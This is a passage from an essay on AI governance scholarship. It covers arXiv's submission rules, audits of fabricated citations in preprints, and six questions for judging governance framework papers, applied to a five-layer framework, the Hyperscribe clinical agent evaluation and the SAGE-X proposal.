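The rule allows authors to write with AI, but arXiv asks them to report significant use and holds every author responsible for the whole text. The threshold is also high, so phrases such as "your data" in the study by Korobkova and colleagues would probably not meet it, because a human colleague could have written them. A generated framework paper would pass easily if its author had read it once and checked that the references exist, even if the framework were useless. Even so, research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule at scale.

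On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. The cap applies in all categories. Boboris calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators could already restrict prolific submitters at their discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of researchers who split one study into several articles.

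The cap is easy to stay under or avoid. It allows 24 papers a year, so someone could submit a new governance framework every month without reaching it. It also counts only the papers a person submits, not every paper they co-author, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions may be rising despite the cap because most papers come from people who submit only one or two, and a limit on individuals does little to slow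 growth in the number of authors.

### Invented references

Two large audits looked for nonexistent references, the easiest trace of unchecked AI output to count. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues carried out *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). The audits covered similar numbers of papers but used different tests, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares.

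| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 2.5 million | About 2.5 million |
| Source | PubMed Central's open-access collection, January 2023 to February 2026 | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, 2020 to 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million with a standard identifier | 111 million |
| Test | Whether the identifier leads to the work cited | Whether a work with that title appears in scholarly databases |
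| Result | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 |

The *Lancet* audit covers only biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, says that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

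These numbers are probably far too low. They amount to about one fabricated reference in 24,000, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025, or one in 370. The main reason for this more than sixtyfold gap is probably that the *Lancet* team skipped more than 28 million references without a standard identifier, which invented papers often lack. The *Lancet* figure is also an average that includes 2023, when fabrication was rarer, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. As Practical Neurology notes, the team estimated how often its accusations were right but not how many fabrications it missed. The team also could not determine the cause of the fabrications, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers.

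Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of invented references statistically. Some real references never match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, and that share was stable until late 2022. The team used it as a baseline and counted only the later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science, law and the humanities. At the SSRN rate, 100 papers with 50 references each would cite about 95 works that do not exist. The excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of language models, which supports the idea that the models caused it.

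Neither audit gives a rate for AI governance or for framework papers. Of the broad fields Zhao and colleagues compared, social science and computer science had markedly higher rates than the rest. Many people who write frameworks work in one of these two fields, which is a reason to check the references in framework papers.

The invented references often list invented authors. On arXiv, the names in these references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real author's profile. Names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A fake reference can therefore look convincing to someone who recognises the name but has not looked for the paper.

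Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, and existing checks missed most of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers, but the team estimates that moderators still let through 78.8% of all invented references. Journals also missed most of them. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained. These data end before arXiv began suspending authors, so they can't show whether the threat of suspension has made people more careful.

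A false reference is a serious fault in a conceptual paper, because the literature is the only outside evidence the paper offers. An author can remove every invented title with an afternoon's searching or an automated checker. Zhao and colleagues point to a more common problem that is harder to detect, in which a real paper is cited for a finding it does not contain. Human authors do this too, as Munn did with the ACM experiment, and a reference checker would not have caught his error.

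### Who bears the cost

The new rules may affect early-career researchers most. A doctoral student with a good position paper on hospital software must now wait for a journal or conference to accept it before posting it in arXiv's computer science section, and may not know anyone who can endorse a first submission. The suspension rule also affects newcomers more. ArXiv papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on comparable papers. This is a reason to teach new authors to check references, and perhaps to warn them before a one-year ban, but not to accept invented references.

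Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has also required every paper to be in English or include a full English translation. Slashdot, summarising a report in *Nature*, puts the share of submissions in other languages at about 1%, which would be roughly 200 a month at the time. Authors may use AI to translate, though Ralph Wijers, then chair of the editorial advisory council, called the results "good but not good enough". Authors who know little English are responsible for mistakes in a translation they can't judge. In a framework paper, one wrongly translated legal term could change who has to do what.

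SSRN is stricter. According to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused all papers not written in English since 1 December 2025, even those with an English abstract, because of the volume of submissions and problems with research integrity. A Brazilian lawyer can no longer use SSRN to post an article in Portuguese about AI in Brazilian courts, so people who don't read Portuguese lose one place where they could have found it through an English abstract.

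Authors can also post their papers elsewhere. After the 2025 rule, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their reviews and position papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. This helps the authors, but it moves weak papers along with strong ones. A fall in the number of position papers on arXiv might also mean only that people had posted them elsewhere.

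Avasthi objects to the cap itself. She argues that arXiv has limited the science it accepts to what its volunteers have time for, even though AI tools now let researchers get from question to result much faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of a month's allowance. Her objection is strong for a laboratory that produces three sound experiments in a month. It is weaker for framework papers because too few of them are tested, and posting a third framework in a month does not make it easier to learn whether the first two work.

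None of this shows that a language model's help makes a paper wrong. The argument that patients cannot consent to something they do not know about is equally sound whether a person or a model wrote it. Avasthi says she had Claude organise her complaints into a blog post, then argued with it and revised the draft where she disagreed. Whether her point about rejected papers is right still depends on how arXiv counts them.

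## How to tell a substantive proposal from a formulaic one

A sound argument can come from a person or a model, so readers have to judge a framework by its text. Researchers in management and information systems faced this problem long before those in AI ethics, because they also publish papers that rest on argument or describe something the author designed. Their standards can help readers judge governance proposals, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

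### What the older standards demand

In 1989, David Whetten, then editor of the *Academy of Management Review*, wrote that an author making a theoretical contribution should state which factors matter, how they relate and why, and for whom, where and when the theory holds. Whetten cared most about the "why". A diagram of boxes and arrows without that explanation is only a description. Adding a box to someone else's diagram is seldom a contribution unless it changes how readers understand the rest. A hospital manager who sees an arrow from "oversight" to "monitoring" still doesn't know why more oversight should improve monitoring.

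Whetten was writing about theories that explain what organisations do, but a governance proposal recommends what they should do, so its "why" may be a moral reason as well as a prediction.

Corley and Gioia (2011), in *Building theory about theory building*, reduce the literature on theoretical contributions to two dimensions, originality and utility, where utility can be scientific or practical. Originality is an awkward criterion for a governance framework, because a hospital may do best by copying rules that already work at another hospital. A journal that insists on novelty gives authors a reason to rename existing rules.

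Methodologists in marketing distinguish four designs for a conceptual article. A synthesis joins scattered literatures into one account, an adaptation revises one theory using another, a typology sorts variants of something into kinds, and a model proposes how concepts affect one another. In all four, the author should explain why they chose these theories over others and state the premises clearly enough for another researcher to reach similar conclusions, which comes close to requiring a reproducible derivation. Many framework papers resemble syntheses or typologies but claim that following the framework's layers will reduce harm, which only a model could support. None of the four designs requires an author to consider whether anyone could make an organisation comply with the framework.

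Design science, a branch of information systems research, is a closer fit because it deals with things people build to solve a problem. Alan Hevner and colleagues' 2004 guidelines required researchers to demonstrate an artefact's utility, quality and efficacy with rigorous methods, such as field studies, experiments or simulations. They accepted informed argument and invented scenarios, like the illustrative case in a typical framework paper, only for especially novel artefacts that nobody could feasibly evaluate any other way.

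In 2016, John Venable and colleagues distinguished formative evaluation, which helps designers improve an artefact, from summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. They also distinguished artificial evaluation, done in a laboratory or on paper, from naturalistic evaluation, which involves real people doing real work. When the main risk is how people will behave, they recommend moving quickly towards real users. That is nearly always the main risk in governance, so a workshop with volunteers is a good first test but not enough on its own.

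Design science fits less well when people disagree about what the artefact is for. A procedure for reviewing loan decisions may save a bank time and make it harder for applicants to complain. Researchers who interviewed only the bank's staff would call it a success.

### Six questions

These standards and the research on responsible AI tools and health frameworks suggest six questions to ask of a framework paper. Some come fairly directly from earlier work, and others are inferences from it.

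| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| Does the paper explain how its author chose each component? | Whetten's "why" and the guidance on conceptual articles |
| Does the framework forbid or require anything that a rival does not? | Inference: Whetten and Corley and Gioia ask for something new, but not for a changed decision |
| Would two users reach the same verdict? | Inference from the use of agreement measures in coding |
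| Does it name who acts, with what authority and at what cost? | Simons and Broniatowski on authority; AGREE-HS on resources |
| Does it state what result would count against it? | Inference from scientific practice; Catapang's evaluation protocol is an example |
| Does the reported check match the claim? | Hevner, Venable, and Berman and colleagues |

The most direct test of whether a framework is formulaic is whether it rules anything out. A framework that tells a hospital to "ensure appropriate oversight" leaves it free to do whatever it had already planned. One that bans X-ray software until someone has tested it on 200 of the hospital's own images can stop a purchase. The number may be wrong, but it is specific enough for people to dispute.

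The question about checks requires a reader to separate claims that authors often run together.

| Claim | Check that could support it |
|---|---|
| The framework reflects the existing literature | A documented search and independent coding by a second person |
| Assessors can apply it consistently | Independent ratings of the same AI systems |
| The intended users can work with it | A trial with those users |
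| It changes decisions or reduces harm | A comparison with similar organisations that do not use it |
| Organisations ought to act this way | An argument with defensible premises and answers to the main objections |

Authors can also announce a check and then leave it to future research. *What is Ethical* (Mahajan, 2025) proposes a framework for AI in higher education. The paper's stated objectives include a plan to "develop and empirically validate" the framework, but the abstract leaves empirical validation to future research.

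### A five-layer framework and a governed AI agent

The five-layer framework and the account of an AI agent in a health record system are useful to compare because both present evidence for a way of governing AI. The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to medical consultations and turns them into entries in the patient's record, such as diagnoses or prescriptions.

| Question | *A five-layer framework for AI governance* | *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* |
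|---|---|---|
| Choice of components | No method for arriving at five layers | A reason for each of four sources of information, but no systematic derivation |
| Difference from rivals | Separate layers for assessment and certification | A score for every new version on the same 823 cases |
| Same verdict | No scoring rule | Numerical scores; details of agreement left to a companion paper |
| Actors, authority and cost | An owner for each layer; no cost estimates | Detailed costs; nobody named with power to suspend the agent |
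| Result that would count against it | None stated | A fall in scores, but no stated pass mark |
| Match between check and claim | Shows that the layers can organise existing material | Good evidence of feasibility, weak evidence of effectiveness |

The first framework has five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. The order is sensible, but the number is hard to explain. The case study on fairness lists the same Indian standard under both standards and assessment procedures, and the paper assigns both layers to standards organisations, which suggests that four layers might be enough. The table for the same case separates tools from metrics, which makes six. One of the paper's two authors also co-wrote an earlier seven-layer model for assessing fairness. The new paper cites that model but doesn't explain how the two fit together,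 so a reader can't tell what would be lost with a different number of layers.

Two users could also disagree about which layers are empty. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* describes IEEE CertifAIEd as a programme that certifies individuals when introducing the certification layer, but as one that assesses AI systems in the fairness case. This affects the result because the case study finds its main gap in certification. The summary table also lists self-certification as an existing mechanism, although, according to the text, organisations generally do not issue such certificates.

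The framework has some substance. It assigns each layer to particular kinds of organisation, and the paper argues that a single regulator for all five layers could be counterproductive because health care and telecommunications need different assessments. Supporters of a central AI agency could dispute that. The paper also warns that compliance may be disproportionately expensive for small companies and recommends subsidised certification, but it does not estimate the cost.

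The weakest part is that the conclusion goes beyond what the case studies tested. According to the conclusion, they demonstrate the framework's "effectiveness in translating regulatory principles into practice", but nobody translated a principle into practice during the study. Two people who knew the field sorted existing laws, standards and software into layers of their own design. This did produce a clear inventory for AI incident reporting, including the lack of a shared definition of an incident and of a common method for judging severity. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the framework offers one way to list such gaps.

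Canvas Medical, the company that develops Hyperscribe, combined four sources of information: scores against clinicians' criteria, comments from clinicians at work, technical performance, and cost. The paper's reason for using all four is that each can reveal problems the others miss, and some of the results support this. For example, the developers redesigned the recording controls after one clinician commented that a paused recording could not be stopped until it was resumed. The scores could not have revealed this problem because they covered only the finished notes. Cost tracking also affected the design. Sending simpler tasks to smaller language models saved an estimated 20% to 30%, while the median quality score stayed at about 95%.

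Twenty clinicians wrote the criteria used to produce the quality scores, covering 823 cases, most from real consultations. For each case, two clinicians independently chose the best and worst of several notes and wrote weighted criteria for what a note should contain. A language model then scored the notes three times. The developers accepted a set of criteria only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. This rule removes criteria that don't separate a clinician's favourite note from their least favourite, but it can also force clinicians to choose between notes that barely differ. One clinician complained of looking for "a distinction without a difference".

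*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* reports tests of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The first four had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%, and the last three between 94.3% and 94.8%. Scores jumped when the developers switched to newer language models, and the paper acknowledges that this probably mattered more than their changes to instructions and data formats. So although the governance process measured a large improvement, a company might have got most of it just by installing the newer models.

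Clinicians' comments also improved, with error reports falling from 78.6% of comments in September 2025 to 30.0% in December. The paper gives no monthly totals, but the smallest numbers that fit its percentages are 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The developers acknowledge that commenters may have been unusually keen users. Clinicians who had given up on the software would not have commented.

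The process is least clear about who can stop the agent. Every new version had to go through the experiments before release, but the paper states no pass mark and does not report that any version failed. Three versions scored slightly below the original, and it is unclear whether clinicians ever used them. One example of a problem under investigation is "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". If one patient's information might be entering another's record, somebody needs the authority to switch the agent off, and the paper does not say who has it.

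The abstract goes beyond feasibility and calls this kind of governance "both achievable and effective". The evidence for "achievable" is good, though it comes from one system whose vendor funded and carried out the work. The paper reports 919 hours of clinicians' time, about $25,000 for computing, and roughly $3,600 for each further version, and another company could use these figures to plan something similar. Showing that the governance is "effective" would require a comparison with a similar agent that lacked it. Still, readers can see this weakness from the paper's own numbers, whereas the five-layer case studies contain no result that could have counted against the framework.

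### A critique of untested frameworks

Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) object to the kind of paper these questions are meant to identify. They reviewed 130 studies for *The Moral Check* and conclude that AI governance is "procedurally mature but scientifically immature", meaning that organisations have plenty of forms and committees but little evidence that these prevent harm. They then propose their own framework, SAGE-X, which would automatically block the release of an AI system that crossed certain limits.

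The complaint is fair, and it agrees with what Berman and colleagues found about tests of effectiveness. Amin and colleagues' most striking evidence for it is a "near-zero correlation" between governance paperwork and "objective safety outcomes". To calculate such a correlation, a researcher might score the completeness of 50 companies' documentation and compare each score with the number of harmful incidents the company's systems caused. Amin and colleagues give no coefficient or sample size and do not define either variable. Their methods section describes a thematic analysis, and their list of supplementary files does not mention a correlation analysis. In the next sentence, they cite five papers for the related point that compliance can hide technical weakness, but report no coefficient from any of them.

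The claim of a "near-zero correlation" is also hard to reconcile with the review's own report of an acute shortage of studies that test whether governance reduces harm. If there is such a shortage, most of the data needed to calculate the correlation do not exist. The review could support the statement that hardly anyone has measured the relationship, but "near-zero correlation" implies that people measured it and found almost none. A hospital deciding whether to abandon its documentation would need to know which is true.

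Documentation could prevent incidents even if a properly calculated correlation between the two were near zero. Companies with the most dangerous systems may also write the most documentation. If it prevented some of their incidents, they could still have about as many as companies with safer systems and less documentation.

The review's figures are also hard to reconcile. The text reports 4,286 records from five databases, but the table of searches adds up to 589. Both give a figure of 518 documents, but in the text this is the number left after screening 2,914 titles and abstracts, and in the table it is the number left after removing duplicates. Amin and colleagues then excluded 388 of the 518. One passage attributes all 388 exclusions to the type of document, such as opinion pieces and vendors' white papers, while another attributes them to low or moderate scores on a tool for appraising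 empirical studies, which would not suit an opinion piece.

SAGE-X does better on authority than most frameworks. It requires an oversight board to approve a system's purpose before anyone spends money on computing, and the board can veto the release. A compliance officer is personally answerable for the risk assessment. Unlike a general call for accountability, these rules could stop a project that managers wanted to continue.

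The release decision depends on a formula called the Moral Check Index:

index = G × (0.35 × foresight + 0.35 × justification + 0.30 × auditing)

Each of the three scores runs from 0 to 100. G is 1 if the system has crossed no critical limit and 0 if it has, so crossing even one reduces the index to zero. A system needs an index of at least 80 for release. In the specimen certificate, scores of 82, 88 and 79 give an index of 83.2, and the system passes.

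Amin and colleagues write that a good score in one area cannot compensate for a safety failure in another, which is true of the critical limits but not of the three scores. A system with 75 for foresight, 90 for justification and 75 for auditing gets 80.25 and passes, while a system with 75 for all three fails. The extra 15 points for justification make up for mediocre results elsewhere, as high marks on one item could in the health researchers' totals.

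Two assessors could also reach different verdicts by using different tables in the same article. The minimum score for justification is 80 in one table and 75 in another. A system that scores 90, 78 and 80, with the 78 for justification, has an index of 82.8, which is high enough for release, but it passes only under the second table. The source of the scores is also unclear. On the specimen certificate, the requirement is a documented reason for 100% of a system's constraints, and the system passes with 88 points. The main text does not explain why it lost 12 points.

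The forecasting requirement is weaker than it looks. Before training a system, developers must estimate the probability of various hazards and achieve a Brier score of 0.25 or less. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the hazard occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If 5 of 100 hazards later occur, a team that gave all 100 a probability of zero would score 0.05 and pass easily, despite having missed all 5.

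These problems would have been easy to find in a trial. Amin and colleagues excluded 118 papers from their review as "conceptual blueprints lacking empirical validation", yet they leave the field tests of SAGE-X to future research. Their criteria also admitted formal designs for frameworks, though, so SAGE-X might have qualified that way. But an untested design cannot support their claim that it turns corporate intentions into "guaranteed sociotechnical outcomes".

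### How the questions can mislead

The six questions suit proposals that produce something to count. For example, an argument that a hospital must not infer patients' illnesses from their shopping data without asking them has no ratings to compare and no budget. A careless reader might therefore fail it on half the questions, although its premises can be challenged like those of any moral argument. A document that belongs to what Ratti calls "ethics and AI" and aims only to orient a debate doesn't need a staffing plan either.

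Measurement can also miss what matters most. The clinicians who wrote the criteria for Hyperscribe found it especially hard to cover treatment plans, including medication changes and orders for scans. A note could score 95% on the criteria and still have a poor treatment plan, which is the part that affects the patient next.

Users of a framework agree most easily on crude questions. Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether a hospital has an AI policy, but may disagree on whether the policy is good. Requiring a framework to differ from other frameworks can reward oddity. One that sent every purchase through seven committees would be distinctive but probably harmful. A wholly familiar framework might still be valuable because a small clinic could follow it.

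The blogger Axbom describes a cartoon by the political philosopher Annette Zimmermann that makes fun of both extremes with imaginary titles of AI ethics papers. In one, researchers who find theory boring offer a very practical framework with 39,238 parameters. In another, philosophers refuse to damage their reputation by doing empirical research. A reader who applied the six questions mechanically would reject the second paper and might well accept the first.

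Authors can also learn to satisfy these questions superficially, by adding a named officer, a table of costs and a paragraph on what would refute the framework. The best defence is to check one claim thoroughly, by recalculating a figure, looking up a citation or applying one category to a real system. A reader can find the problem with the Brier score in SAGE-X this way in a minute, but could easily miss it among the formulas.

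Readers can also ask for records that authors are unlikely to have unless they did the work, such as individual ratings, a dated protocol or the results of a version that failed. For example, the Hyperscribe team reported that three successive changes did not improve the median score, a result that an author who was only imitating a test would have little reason to include.

Nobody has tested the six questions either. Researchers could have pairs of readers independently answer each question for the same 20 framework papers, then calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each question. Readers would probably agree more on the question about who acts than on the one about rivals, because their answers to the second depend on which rivals they know. For now, the questions are better used as prompts for close reading than as a score out of six.

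### Citation counts, journal rank and AI detectors

Close reading takes time, so editors and managers look for quicker signs of quality, most often citation counts. But people cite frameworks for many reasons besides having used them. Amin and colleagues cite the five-layer framework in a sentence about existing detailed classifications of governance processes, just before arguing that such processes do little for safety. The citation raises the framework's count, though it is closer to criticism than to praise and didn't require anyone to try the framework. New papers also have few citations whatever their merits, and papers in large fields are cited faster than papers in small ones.

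Journal rank is a poor guide to a single article because it usually reflects an average, which a few heavily cited articles can raise. Peer review removes some weak papers, but the five-layer framework appeared in a journal with its claim of validation. Reviewers at other journals passed health reviews with percentages above 100 and totals that did not add up. A strict editor may also reject a sound but unoriginal set of rules that hospitals could use.

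AI detectors estimate whether a model produced a text, not whether the proposal in it is any good. They make mistakes in both directions, and early ones wrongly flagged many essays by people writing in a second language. Even a perfect detector would not help much. Amin and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to improve their English, so a detector might flag some of their sentences, but it would not have found their two different pass marks for justification.
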